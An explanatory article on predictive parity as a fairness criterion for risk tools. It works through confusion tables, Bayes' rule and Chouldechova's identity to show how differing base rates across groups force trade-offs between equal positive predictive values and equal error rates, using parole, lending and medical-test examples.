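# Predictive parity when base rates differ: how unequal prevalence changes the reliability of positive predictions across groups

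## What does it mean for a positive prediction to be equally reliable in two groups?

Predictive parity is a fairness criterion for tools that predict a yes-or-no outcome for a person, such as whether police will arrest a parolee again or whether a borrower will repay a loan. A positive prediction is a prediction that the outcome will occur. A tool satisfies predictive parity when its positive predictions are correct equally often in every group being compared, such as men and women. Under this criterion, as *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) puts it, a positive prediction "should carry the same meaning regardless of group membership".

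Predictive parity is one of several statistical criteria that compare predictions with what later happened. As Hedden notes in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), these criteria can be applied without knowing how a tool works, and to any prediction, whether it comes from machine learning, a questionnaire or human judgement. Predictive parity became widely known through a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool for American courts, whose maker defended it by arguing that it met this criterion. The criterion raises a difficulty when the outcome is more common in one group than in another, as is often the case with rearrest and loan repayment.

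### The two-by-two table

The measures in this debate all come from a two-by-two table called a confusion table or confusion matrix. Its rows sort people by what happened, and its columns by what the tool predicted. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with 1,000 imaginary women on parole. A woman fails if police arrest her again and succeeds otherwise, and failure counts as the positive outcome.

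| | Tool predicts failure | Tool predicts success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman fails | 300 true positives (TP) | 200 false negatives (FN) | 500 |
| Woman succeeds | 200 false positives (FP) | 300 true negatives (TN) | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of the group in which the outcome occurs, here 500 of 1,000. The selection rate is the share that receives a positive prediction, also 500 of 1,000. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive predictions that are correct, here 300 of 500, or 60 percent. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative predictions that are correct, also 300 of 500.

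The two error rates use the row totals as denominators. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of positive predictions among people for whom the outcome does not occur, which here is 200 of the 500 women who succeed. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of negative predictions among people for whom the outcome does occur, which here is 200 of the 500 women who fail. The true positive rate (TPR) is one minus the FNR. The error ratio is the number of false positives divided by the number of false negatives.

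Berk and colleagues then consider a group of 1,500 men. They double the counts in the top row and keep the bottom row the same, which raises the base rate without changing either error rate. In another version, they adjust the tool for men so that it makes as many false positives as false negatives.

| Measure | Formula | Women | Men | Men, retuned tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | TP, FN, FP, TN | 300, 200, 200, 300 | 600, 400, 200, 300 | 800, 200, 200, 300 |
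| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all | 50% | 53% | 67% |
| PPV | TP / (TP + FP) | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| NPV | TN / (TN + FN) | 60% | 43% | 60% |
| FPR | FP / (FP + TN) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| FNR | FN / (FN + TP) | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Error ratio | FP / FN | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

### Dividing by predictions or by outcomes

PPV and FPR are easy to confuse because both depend on the number of false positives. The original tool produces 200 false positives among the men. These are 25 percent of the 800 men predicted to fail, which is one minus the PPV, and 40 percent of the 500 men who succeeded, which is the FPR.

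The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as the share of people predicted to have a trait who don't have it, but that is one minus the PPV. By that formula, the rate would be 40 percent for the women and 25 percent for the men, so the tool would seem to err against women. The usual formula gives the same rate for both sexes.

PPV and NPV condition on the prediction, while FPR and FNR condition on the outcome. Y = 1 means that the outcome occurs, and Ŷ = 1 means that the tool predicts it. PPV is P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), the probability of the outcome given a positive prediction. FPR is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), the probability of a positive prediction given that the outcome does not occur.

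A parole board knows the prediction but not yet whether the prisoner will fail, so PPV and NPV are the figures it can act on. Berk and colleagues chose the phrase "conditional use" because the predicted outcome is what people in the field have to work with. Mitchell and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, likewise say that equality of predictive values reflects the decision-maker's viewpoint. Error rates apply later, once the outcomes are known, and are the natural measure for a man who stayed out of trouble and wants to know how often the tool marked people like him as dangerous.

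*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives an argument for each of two kinds of equality between groups, using scores rather than yes-or-no predictions. The first is that a given score should go with the same frequency of the outcome in both groups. Otherwise, the decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with that score differently according to their group. Likewise, in the parole example, a board that knows that 75 percent of men predicted to fail do so, but only 60 percent of women, has reason to take the prediction more seriously for a man, so sex still affects the decision. The second is that people who behave alike should be treated alike. People who never reoffend have done nothing to deserve higher risk scores in one group than in the other.

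### The main definitions

Berk and colleagues list six definitions of fairness, each of which requires some quantity to be equal across groups. Overall accuracy equality requires the same share of correct predictions in each group. The original tool meets it, with 60 percent for both sexes, but the definition counts correct predictions of success and failure equally, even though in many settings one matters more than the other. Statistical parity requires equal selection rates, which here are 50 and 53 percent. Critics object that it can force bad decisions, such as keeping harmless Muslim prisoners locked up so that Muslims and Christians leave prison in equal proportions.

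Their third definition, conditional procedure accuracy equality, requires equal FPR and equal FNR. Its more familiar names are "error rate balance", used in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a study of tools that predict reoffending, and "equalized odds", used by many computer scientists. The original tool satisfies this definition exactly, but it fails both requirements of conditional use accuracy equality, which are equal PPV and equal NPV.

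Treatment equality requires the ratio of the number of false positives to the number of false negatives to be the same in each group. Berk and colleagues interpret this ratio as the relative weight given to the two errors. If a tool makes 60 false positives and 20 false negatives, one false negative in effect counts as much as three false positives. In the parole example, the ratio is 1 for the women and 0.5 for the men, so a false positive counts the same as a false negative for women and twice as much for men. Hedden distinguishes treatment equality from a similar criterion that compares the ratio of the FPR to the FNR, which is 1 for both sexes here. The sixth definition, total fairness, requires satisfying the other five at once, which Berk and colleagues think is unattainable outside highly artificial simulations.

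Many tools produce a score instead of a yes or no. For these tools, the counterpart of equal predictive values is calibration within groups, which means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often whatever their group. If 37 percent of women with a score of 7 fail, then 37 percent of men with a score of 7 must fail too. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term more strictly, requiring the score to be a probability that matches the observed frequency, so that in each group 37 percent of people with a score of 0.37 fail. The looser definition is enough for comparing groups.

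A score becomes a prediction once someone picks a threshold and counts everyone who scores at or above it as positive. Chouldechova points out that calibration does not guarantee predictive parity at that threshold, because the people counted as positive have a range of scores, and the mix of scores can differ between groups.

### Predictive parity and conditional use accuracy equality

Chouldechova defines predictive parity as equal PPV across groups at a given threshold, with no condition on NPV. Berk and colleagues' conditional use accuracy equality also requires equal NPV, so the two definitions differ, although Berk and colleagues write that they are the same.

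Calibration is the closer match among her definitions. When a score takes only two values, high and low, calibration requires the failure rate among people with the high score to be the same in both groups (equal PPV), and likewise among people with the low score (equal NPV). Calibration therefore guarantees predictive parity in this case, but predictive parity doesn't constrain failure rates among people with the low score. Berk and colleagues are thus only half right when they remark in a note that predictive parity and calibration coincide in a two-by-two table.

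Other authors mostly keep the terms apart. Hedden lists equal PPV and equal NPV as separate criteria and reserves the longer name for the two together, and *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) does the same. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, describe predictive parity as conditional use accuracy for positive predictions alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, explains predictive parity as an equal likelihood of reoffending among people with the same score, which is calibration.

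A tool can pass predictive parity, the weaker test, and still fail conditional use accuracy equality, the stronger one, but the reverse cannot happen. *Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) gives an example from lending. Verma and Rubin trained a standard statistical classifier on a German data set of 1,000 loan applicants and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. A positive prediction meant good credit, and it was right for 73 percent of the men and 74 percent of the women who received it. Verma and Rubin treat this difference as negligible, so the classifier passes predictive parity. It fails conditional use accuracy equality because predictions of bad credit were right for 49 percent of the men and 63 percent of the women who received them.

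If a lender followed this classifier, its approvals would be about equally safe for both sexes, but 51 percent of the men it refused would have good credit, compared with 37 percent of the women. Someone who checked only predictive parity would miss this difference. The example is an exercise on a small data set, and we can learn little from it about actual lenders, but the arithmetic applies generally.

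Observed percentages in finite groups will rarely match exactly, even when a tool treats the groups alike, so Hedden states the criteria in terms of expected percentages.

### Which outcome counts as positive

Berk and colleagues call failure on parole the positive outcome because it is the reason for assessing risk, though they admit that the label is arbitrary. Chouldechova makes the same choice. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) instead tests predictive parity with "no recidivism" as the positive class.

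Swapping the positive and negative labels turns every PPV into an NPV and every FPR into an FNR. This does not affect whether a classifier satisfies most of the definitions. Conditional use accuracy equality requires both PPV and NPV to be equal across groups, and error rate balance requires the same of FPR and FNR, so the swap leaves both requirements unchanged. Treatment equality is also unaffected, because the swap inverts the error ratio in both groups. Predictive parity requires only PPV to be equal, so a classifier can satisfy it under one labeling and not the other.

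Whether predictions satisfy predictive parity can depend on which outcome is called positive. With the tool retuned for men, predictions of failure are right 80 percent of the time for men and 60 percent of the time for women, while predictions of success are right 60 percent of the time for both. The predictions therefore violate predictive parity if failure is the positive outcome but satisfy it if success is, even though each person's prediction and outcome stay the same. Similarly, the German credit classifier satisfies predictive parity when good credit is the positive outcome but would violate it if bad credit were.

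A claim of predictive parity is incomplete unless it specifies the outcome being predicted. In criminal justice, a positive prediction is usually a prediction of rearrest, and it tends to lead to detention or stricter conditions. In lending, it is usually a prediction of repayment, and it leads to a loan. A false positive in criminal justice is therefore a person who is restricted but does not go on to reoffend, while a false positive in lending is a borrower who gets a loan and fails to repay it. In lending, the person with the most cause for complaint is the false negative, who was refused a loan but would have repaid it. Equal PPV means that warnings are equally reliable across groups of parolees, or that approvals are equally safe across groups of borrowers.

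When the base rate differs between two groups, a tool whose positive predictions are sometimes right and sometimes wrong cannot have the same PPV, FPR and FNR in both. Anyone who builds or judges such a tool must therefore decide whether the PPV should be equal, even though the FPR, the FNR or both will then differ.

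## How does the base rate change the chance that a positive prediction is correct?

A positive prediction is more likely to be correct when the outcome it predicts is common, which is why the parole tool had a higher PPV for men than for women despite equal error rates. The same calculation gives the size of the difference for predictions of rearrest and for positive medical tests.

### Counting correct and incorrect predictions

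Suppose a parole board applies a tool to N people, and police will later arrest a share p of them, so p is the base rate. The tool predicts rearrest for a share TPR of those N·p people, which gives N·p·TPR true positives. The other N·(1 − p) people will stay out of trouble, but the tool predicts rearrest for a share FPR of them, which gives N·(1 − p)·FPR false positives. Dividing the true positives by all the positive predictions gives the PPV, and N cancels out:

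PPV = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

The same count for negative predictions gives the NPV:

NPV = (1 − p)·(1 − FPR) / ((1 − p)·(1 − FPR) + p·FNR)

Both formulas are cases of Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a prediction given the outcome into the probability of the outcome given the prediction. *Diagnostic tests 2* (Altman and Bland, 1994) gives the same formulas for doctors, who call the TPR "sensitivity" and one minus the FPR "specificity".

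The formulas always hold for a group if p, TPR and FPR all come from that group. If the TPR and FPR come from one population and the base rate from another, the result is a forecast and can be wrong.

### The odds form

The role of the base rate is easier to see with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by one minus its probability, so a probability of 75 percent means odds of 3, and 50 percent means odds of 1. The odds that a positive prediction is correct are the number of true positives divided by the number of false positives, which is p·TPR divided by (1 − p)·FPR. This splits into two factors:

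PPV / (1 − PPV) = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR

The first factor is the base-rate odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more likely a positive prediction is for a person who will have the outcome than for one who won't. When the likelihood ratio is 1, a positive prediction carries no information and the PPV simply equals the base rate. For negative predictions, the corresponding equation is:

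NPV / (1 − NPV) = (1 − p) / p × (1 − FPR) / FNR

Altman and Bland's example is a study of liver scans. Of the 263 patients with abnormal scans, 231 had an abnormal liver, so the PPV was 88 percent. Three quarters of all the patients had an abnormal liver, so the base-rate odds were 3. The likelihood ratio was 2.41, and multiplying the two gives odds of 7.2, which is again a PPV of 88 percent. If doctors used the same scan in a clinic where a quarter of patients had an abnormal liver, the base-rate odds would be one third and the PPV would be 45 percent. The NPV would rise to 95 percent, from 67 percent in the original study (54 of 81 normal scans, which the article misprints as 0.59).

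A test with a high likelihood ratio can still have a low PPV if the base rate is low. Vrieze (2016), in *Base Rates and Bayes’ Theorem*, a set of lecture slides for psychologists, imagines a test with a TPR of 87.5 percent and an FPR of 10 percent, which give a likelihood ratio of 8.75. Its positive results are correct 74 percent of the time in a clinic where 25 percent of patients have the disease, but only 8 percent of the time in a clinic where 1 percent have it.

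The base-rate odds in the first clinic are 33 times those in the second. For positive results to be equally reliable in both, the second clinic would need a test with a likelihood ratio of about 289. If the TPR stayed the same, the FPR would have to fall from 10 percent to 0.3 percent. Vrieze also considers a second, independent test with a likelihood ratio of 14. In the clinic with the rare disease, a patient who tested positive on both tests would have only a 55 percent chance of being ill.

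### One tool at four base rates

In the next table, only the base rate changes. The TPR stays at 70 percent and the FPR at 20 percent, so the likelihood ratio is always 3.5. The counts are per 1,000 people.

| Base rate | Base-rate odds | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 350 | 100 | 150 | 400 | 78% | 73% |
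| 30% | 0.43 | 210 | 140 | 90 | 560 | 60% | 86% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 70 | 180 | 30 | 720 | 28% | 96% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 35 | 190 | 15 | 760 | 16% | 98% |

As the base rate falls from 50 to 5 percent, the PPV falls from 78 to 16 percent. The number of false positives less than doubles. Most of the fall in PPV comes from the true positives, which drop from 350 to 35 because fewer people have the predicted outcome. Negative predictions become more reliable for the same reason. The error ratio rises from below 1 at a base rate of 50 percent to 6 at 10 percent and almost 13 at 5 percent.

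A rise in the base rate increases the PPV most when the base rate is low. Near zero, each extra percentage point on the base rate adds about as many points to the PPV as the likelihood ratio, here 3.5. The increase gets smaller as the base rate rises, and near 100 percent each extra point adds less than a third of a point. For an informative tool, small changes in prevalence can therefore produce large changes in PPV near the low extreme but not the high one, although *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, by Asiaee and Aryan, states that they can do so near either. If the base rate in the table rose from 90 to 95 percent, the PPV would go from 97 to 99 percent, while the NPV would fall from 23 to 12 percent.

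A gap of a few points between two groups' base rates therefore matters most when the outcome is rare. At base rates of 5 and 10 percent, the PPVs in the table differ by 12 points. A data set that overstates the base rate also overstates the PPV, as happened with the COMPAS sample that the news organization ProPublica published.

### Comparing a tool with the base rate alone

The psychologists Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than predicting from the base rates alone. They complained that researchers almost never reported base rates, which made it difficult or impossible to check whether most tests met this minimum standard.

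According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* (1993), they also noticed that their colleagues tended to treat the sensitivity of a sign as its predictive accuracy, which confuses TPR with PPV. The tool in the table always has a TPR of 70 percent, but its PPV is 70 percent only when the base rate is 40 percent, because the tool then makes as many false positives as false negatives.

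When an outcome is uncommon, the most accurate prediction without the tool is that it will happen to nobody. Using the tool changes the prediction only for the people it marks as positive. Each true positive adds a correct prediction and each false positive removes one, so the tool improves accuracy only if its PPV is above 50 percent. At a base rate of 10 percent, the tool in the table is correct for 790 of 1,000 people, while predicting no rearrest for everyone is correct for 900. When the outcome happens to most people, the most accurate blanket prediction is that it will happen to everyone, and the tool is more accurate only if its NPV is above 50 percent.

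Vrieze gives figures for a scale from the MMPI, a widely used personality questionnaire. With a cutoff of 90, the scale identifies every true case and wrongly flags 32 percent of non-cases. At a base rate of 45 percent, the PPV (the share of positive predictions that are correct) is 72 percent. The scale classifies 82 percent of people correctly, compared with 55 percent for the blanket prediction that no one is a case. At a base rate of 16 percent, the PPV is 38 percent, and the scale classifies 74 percent of people correctly, compared with 84 percent for the blanket prediction.

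This comparison counts both kinds of error equally. A parole board that thinks releasing a violent man is much worse than holding a harmless one may have good reason to use a tool with a PPV of 28 percent. But most of the tool's positive predictions would still be wrong, and the board needs to know this to decide what a positive prediction justifies.

### What equal PPV requires

The odds form also shows what it takes for a tool to satisfy predictive parity. Two groups, A and B, have the same PPV when their odds of a correct positive prediction are the same:

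(base-rate odds of A) × (likelihood ratio of A) = (base-rate odds of B) × (likelihood ratio of B)

If the base rate is higher in group A than in group B, a positive prediction can be equally reliable in both groups only if it is weaker evidence in A. Its likelihood ratio must be lower in A by the same factor by which the odds of the outcome, before any prediction, are higher.

Suppose the base rates are 50 percent in A and 30 percent in B. In B, the tool has a TPR of 70 percent and an FPR of 20 percent, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.5 and a PPV of 60 percent. The base-rate odds are 1 in A and 3/7 in B, so the same PPV in A requires a likelihood ratio of 3.5 × 3/7, or 1.5. If the tool keeps the same FPR in A, its TPR there must be 30 percent. If it keeps the same TPR, its FPR must be 47 percent. Many other pairs would work, such as a TPR of 60 percent and an FPR of 40 percent, but none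 matches both rates in B. Equalizing the predictive values therefore changes who bears the errors.

When base rates differ between groups, a tool generally cannot have both predictive parity and error rate balance. If the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the same in both groups, so is the likelihood ratio, TPR/FPR. The positive predictive values (PPVs) can then be equal only if the base rates are too. The exceptions are tools whose positive predictions are all correct or all wrong. For example, a tool with an FPR of zero has a PPV of 100 percent at any base rate.

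Equal reliability requires weaker evidence for the group with the higher base rate, because the PPV describes what a decision-maker should believe after seeing the prediction, and this includes what the base rate already implied. In group A the chance of rearrest was 50 percent before the prediction, so a positive prediction has to add only 10 points to reach 60 percent. In group B the chance was 30 percent, so it has to add 30 points.

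### The parole example again

In the parole data of Berk and colleagues, the original tool has the same error rates for women and men, so it also has the same likelihood ratio, 1.5. The base-rate odds of failure are 1 for women and 2 for men. Multiplying these by 1.5 gives odds of 1.5 and 3, which correspond to PPVs of 60 and 75 percent. For predictions of success, the base-rate odds are 1 for women and 0.5 for men. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 1.5 and 0.75, which correspond to NPVs of 60 and 43 percent.

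Berk and colleagues point out that people could see these differences as unfair to either sex. Among prisoners predicted to succeed, 57 percent of the men fail, compared with 40 percent of the women. If a prediction of success helps a prisoner get out, these errors arguably favor men. But the tool predicts success for 50 percent of the women and 47 percent of the men, which slightly favors women. The tool also predicts failure for only 53 percent of the men, although 67 percent of all the men fail. A board that noticed this might discount the predictions for men, which would bring sex into the decision even if nobody intended it.

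By Meehl and Rosen's standard, the tool isn't worth using for the men. Its predictions are correct for 60 percent of them, while predicting failure for every man would be correct for about 67 percent. For the women, the tool is also correct 60 percent of the time, but predicting the same outcome for every woman would be correct only 50 percent of the time. A tool with equal error rates across groups can therefore do better than the base rate in one group and worse in the other.

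A higher base rate makes positive predictions more reliable if nothing else changes. Berk and colleagues' own parole example shows this, but they get the direction wrong in a remark about diabetes. They note that the base rate among Hispanic, Black and Native American people can be as much as double that among non-Hispanic white people, and infer that predictions of diabetes would be wrong more often in the groups with more diabetes, other things equal. But with the likelihood ratio of 3.5 from the table, doubling the base rate from 10 to 20 percent raises the PPV from 28 to 47 percent. It also lowers the NPV from 96 to 91 percent, so the added danger for these groups is that a doctor wrongly tells them they are healthy.

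### When base rates change over time

The same arithmetic applies when one group's base rate changes after someone has built and checked a tool. Asiaee and Aryan describe a hospital that trained a model on 2019 data to satisfy error rate balance. By 2023, the disease has become much more common in one demographic group but not in another.

If only the prevalence p changed between 2019 and 2023, people with the disease in a given group still have the same mix of symptoms and test results as before, and so do people without it. The model's scores therefore have the same distribution as before among the sick and among the healthy. If the threshold also stays the same, so do the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), and a model that satisfied error rate balance in 2019 still satisfies it in 2023. However, the positive predictive value (PPV) changes because it depends on p.

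Asiaee and Aryan checked this on simulated data with two groups. They swapped the groups' base rates, from 30 and 50 percent to 50 and 30 percent, without changing the classifier. After the swap, the gaps in TPR and FPR added up to only 3 points, while the PPV gap was 14 points. When they reset the thresholds to bring the selection rates closer together, the PPV gap grew to 23 points. The simulation had the assumption built in, and so did their test on census data, which they resampled to keep the features stable. The results therefore confirm the algebra, but they are not evidence that the features stay stable when prevalence changes in practice.

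Predictive parity can still hold after such a change in base rates. Parity held at first, so A's base-rate odds times its likelihood ratio equaled the same product for B. Because the likelihood ratios have not changed, the two products remain equal only if both groups' base-rate odds have grown or shrunk by the same factor.

Asiaee and Aryan state this more loosely. Under their theorem, parity can hold at two different times if the groups have equal likelihood ratios or if the base rates satisfy some nonlinear constraint. An equation in their proof simplifies to the condition on odds. When the likelihood ratios are equal, parity still requires the groups to have equal base rates both before and after the change, so equal likelihood ratios alone are not enough.

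The next table starts from the example above, with likelihood ratios of 1.5 in A and 3.5 in B.

| Change | Base rate in A | Base rate in B | PPV in A | PPV in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Only A's base rate falls | 40% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Both fall by 10 points | 40% | 20% | 50% | 47% |
| Both fall by a fifth | 40% | 24% | 50% | 53% |
| Both odds fall by a third | 40% | 22% | 50% | 50% |

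Changes that look even-handed, such as both base rates falling by the same number of percentage points or by the same percentage, still break parity. The gaps are smaller than when only one group's base rate changes, though, and an auditor might reasonably tolerate them. The last row shows that parity can hold even when the tool gets worse. Positive predictions are now right only half the time in both groups, down from 60 percent, and a board that still relied on the old figure would be too harsh on everyone.

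A court or hospital can notice drift early by watching the selection rate, which it knows long before it learns the outcomes. The selection rate equals FPR + p·(TPR − FPR), so it changes linearly with the base rate p. If a tool has a TPR of 70 percent and an FPR of 20 percent, and the share of a group it marks as positive falls from 35 to 25 percent, then the group's base rate has fallen from 30 to 10 percent and the PPV from 60 to 28 percent. One of Asiaee and Aryan's two methods for estimating new base rates works on this principle. They add that restoring predictive parity without any new outcome data is much harder than restoring equal selection rates.

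### Do the error rates stay fixed?

All of these forecasts apply the TPR and FPR from one population to another with a different base rate. Medical researchers have tested whether this is valid, because they often have many studies of the same test from places with different base rates of the disease.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016) cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, each of which pooled several studies of one test. In about a third of the meta-analyses, prevalence had a statistically significant association with the TPR or the FPR. On average, the FPR was 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points higher for each additional percentage point of prevalence. The TPR had no consistent pattern with prevalence.

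*The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a much larger analysis, found that both the TPR and the FPR were higher where the disease was more common. It used 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses and, within each meta-analysis, compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence to the quarter with the lowest. In the high-prevalence studies, the odds that a test detected a true case were 1.47 times as high, and the odds that it cleared a healthy person were 0.47 times as high.

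The change in the FPR affects the PPV more than the change in the TPR does. If the tool in the first table had a TPR of 70 percent and an FPR of 20 percent in a low-prevalence population, then by Murad and colleagues' ratios it would have a TPR of about 77 percent and an FPR of about 35 percent in a high-prevalence one. The likelihood ratio would fall from 3.5 to 2.2. At a base rate of 50 percent, the PPV would then be 69 percent instead of the 78 percent in the table. This is still far above the 28 percent at a base rate of 10 percent, so the fixed-rate calculation correctly shows that the PPV rises with the base rate but overstates the increase.

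Assuming that error rates stay fixed when the base rate changes can sometimes give badly wrong results. One of the 23 meta-analyses covered CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. Where 25 percent of patients had a clot, the estimated TPR was 69 percent and the FPR was 3 percent. Where 82 percent had one, the estimated TPR was 98 percent and the FPR was 42 percent. The likelihood ratio was about ten times lower in the second setting, which nearly canceled out the difference in base rates. The PPV works out to 88 percent in the first setting and 91 percent in the second, whereas fixed error rates would have implied a large difference. This is an extreme example, since most of the 23 meta-analyses showed no significant association between the base rate and error rates.

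Murad and colleagues think the spectrum effect, meaning differences in how ill patients are, explains part of the pattern. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for instance, when blood sugar passes a cutoff. In a population with higher blood sugar overall, more of the diabetics are far above the cutoff, where a test easily detects them, and more of the healthy people are just below it, where a test easily mistakes them for diabetics. The TPR and FPR therefore both rise with prevalence, although prevalence itself doesn't cause either increase. Other possible explanations include how doctors refer patients to specialists and errors in the diagnoses that researchers check the test against.

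The same test can also have different likelihood ratios in different groups at the same time. The review of the spectrum effect mentions an exercise test for heart disease whose likelihood ratio was 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in patients with higher blood pressure.

These studies are all medical, so they don't show how much error rates vary in courts or banks. But the mechanism requires only that the outcome depend on something that varies by degree and that the tool measure it imperfectly, which is plausibly true of rearrest. If one group has a higher base rate because its members are generally at somewhat higher risk, those who are never rearrested will also tend to be rated as riskier, and the group will have a higher FPR. Asiaee and Aryan's assumption is safest over short periods in which baseline risk changes and little else does. There is less reason to expect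 equal error rates in two different groups, so an auditor needs to measure each group's PPV from recent outcomes instead of calculating it from error rates found elsewhere.

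## What happens to false positives and false negatives when predictive values are made equal?

When base rates differ, making positive predictions equally reliable in two groups makes the groups' error rates differ. If negative predictions must also be equally reliable, the group with the higher base rate always has the higher false positive rate and the lower false negative rate. The examples here come mostly from criminal justice, where a positive prediction is a prediction of rearrest.

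### Chouldechova's identity

Suppose a tool assesses N people, and police later arrest a share p of them. The tool correctly predicts rearrest for N·p·(1 − FNR) people, who are the true positives. The PPV then determines the number of false positives. At a PPV of 60 percent, for instance, there are 40 false positives for every 60 true positives. In general, the number of false positives is the number of true positives times (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the N·(1 − p) people who are not rearrested gives the FPR:

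FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

This is the odds form solved for the FPR, and Chouldechova used it to show that predictive parity conflicts with error rate balance. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are the same for both, so their FPRs must differ in the same proportion as their base-rate odds. With base rates of 50 and 30 percent, the FPR is 2.3 times as high in the first group. This ratio is the same however accurate the tool is, as long as the tool makes some false positives.

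### When the conflict disappears

There is no conflict if the base rates are equal. If they differ, the only tools that avoid the conflict are those mentioned earlier, whose positive predictions are all correct or all wrong. A tool that makes no false positives can have any FNR, as long as it is the same in both groups. A tool whose positive predictions are all wrong has an FNR of 100 percent in both groups, and its FPRs can be equal. A tool that makes no positive predictions has no PPV to compare.

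Many accounts mention only perfect prediction. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, solve the identity for the base rate:

p = PPV·FPR / (PPV·FPR + (1 − PPV)·TPR)

If two groups have the same PPV, FPR and TPR, this formula gives them the same base rate, except when there are no false positives. The formula then becomes 0/0, even if the tool misses most of the people who will be rearrested. Patty and Penn (2022) describe this exception correctly in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, but Garg and colleagues limit it to perfect prediction and conclude that the base rates must be equal in all other cases.

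Equal error rates are much harder to achieve when NPV must be equal as well as PPV. Suppose a tool flags 40 percent of the people who will be rearrested and nobody else. At base rates of 50 and 30 percent, its PPV is 100 percent in both groups, but its NPV is 63 percent in the first and 80 percent in the second. To equalize NPV while keeping error rates equal, the tool would also have to make no false negatives, so it would have to be perfect. The only other tool that meets these conditions is one that is wrong about everyone, and reversing its predictions would make it perfect.

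A tool that predicts failure for everybody, or at random, does not avoid the conflict either, because its PPV in each group equals that group's base rate. In an example from Berk and colleagues, 80 percent of men and 29 percent of women fail, so random predictions of failure are right 80 percent of the time for men and 29 percent of the time for women.

### What can give way

For an ordinary tool, at least one of the PPV, the FPR and the FNR must differ between the groups. The next table lists the rates found earlier for group B (base rate 30 percent) and group A (base rate 50 percent), along with the number of errors per 1,000 people.

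| Group | TPR | FPR | PPV | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 70% | 20% | 60% | 140 | 90 |
| A, letting the FPR differ | 70% | 47% | 60% | 233 | 150 |
| A, letting the FNR differ | 30% | 20% | 60% | 100 | 350 |
| A, letting the PPV differ | 70% | 20% | 78% | 100 | 150 |
| A, with B's PPV and selection rate | 42% | 28% | 60% | 140 | 290 |

If the FPR is allowed to differ, the tool wrongly flags 233 people in group A instead of 100. Letting the FNR differ avoids these extra false positives, but the tool then misses 350 of the 500 people who will be rearrested. Garg and colleagues note that predictive parity is compatible with equal TPRs, but warn that the difference in FPR may be too large for some uses.

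The last row combines predictive parity with statistical parity. Garg and colleagues show that this is possible if the TPRs are inversely proportional to the base rates. Here the base rates are 50 percent in A and 30 percent in B, a ratio of 5 to 3, and the TPRs are 42 percent and 70 percent, a ratio of 3 to 5. The tool flags 350 people per 1,000 in each group, and the same share of those flags is correct, but group A has both a higher FPR and a higher FNR.

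Under predictive parity, the group with the higher base rate must have a higher FPR, a higher FNR, or both. Its likelihood ratio (TPR/FPR) has to be lower than the other group's, which requires a lower TPR, and so a higher FNR, or a higher FPR. Predictive parity alone does not determine which of these occurs.

### Making negative predictions equally reliable too

Conditional use accuracy equality removes this choice. People who are rearrested either received a positive prediction or a negative one. If s is the selection rate, the first kind make up a share s·PPV of the group, and the second kind a share (1 − s)·(1 − NPV). Together they make up the base rate:

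p = s·PPV + (1 − s)·(1 − NPV)

Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, start from this equation. Solving it for s gives:

s = (p + NPV − 1) / (PPV + NPV − 1)

We can calculate a group's selection rate from its base rate, PPV and NPV, and then fill in the whole two-by-two table. Two groups with equal predictive values but different base rates must have different tables.

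Suppose the PPV is 60 percent and the NPV is 80 percent in both groups. The counts are per 1,000 people.

| Measure | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 75% | 25% |
| True positives | 450 | 150 |
| False positives | 300 | 100 |
| False negatives | 50 | 150 |
| True negatives | 200 | 600 |
| TPR | 90% | 50% |
| FPR | 60% | 14% |
| Error ratio | 6.0 | 0.67 |
| Correct predictions | 65% | 75% |

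A judge could trust each prediction equally in both groups. But a person who will not be rearrested has a 60 percent chance of being flagged if they are in the first group and 14 percent if they are in the second. The tool misses a tenth of the people in the first group who will be rearrested and half of those in the second. The groups also differ in selection rate, error ratio and overall accuracy, so the tool fails statistical parity, treatment equality and overall accuracy equality.

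The difference in selection rates equals the difference in base rates divided by PPV + NPV − 1. Here this divisor is 0.4, so a 20-point gap in base rates becomes a 50-point gap in selection rates. A weaker tool has a smaller divisor and therefore magnifies the gap more.

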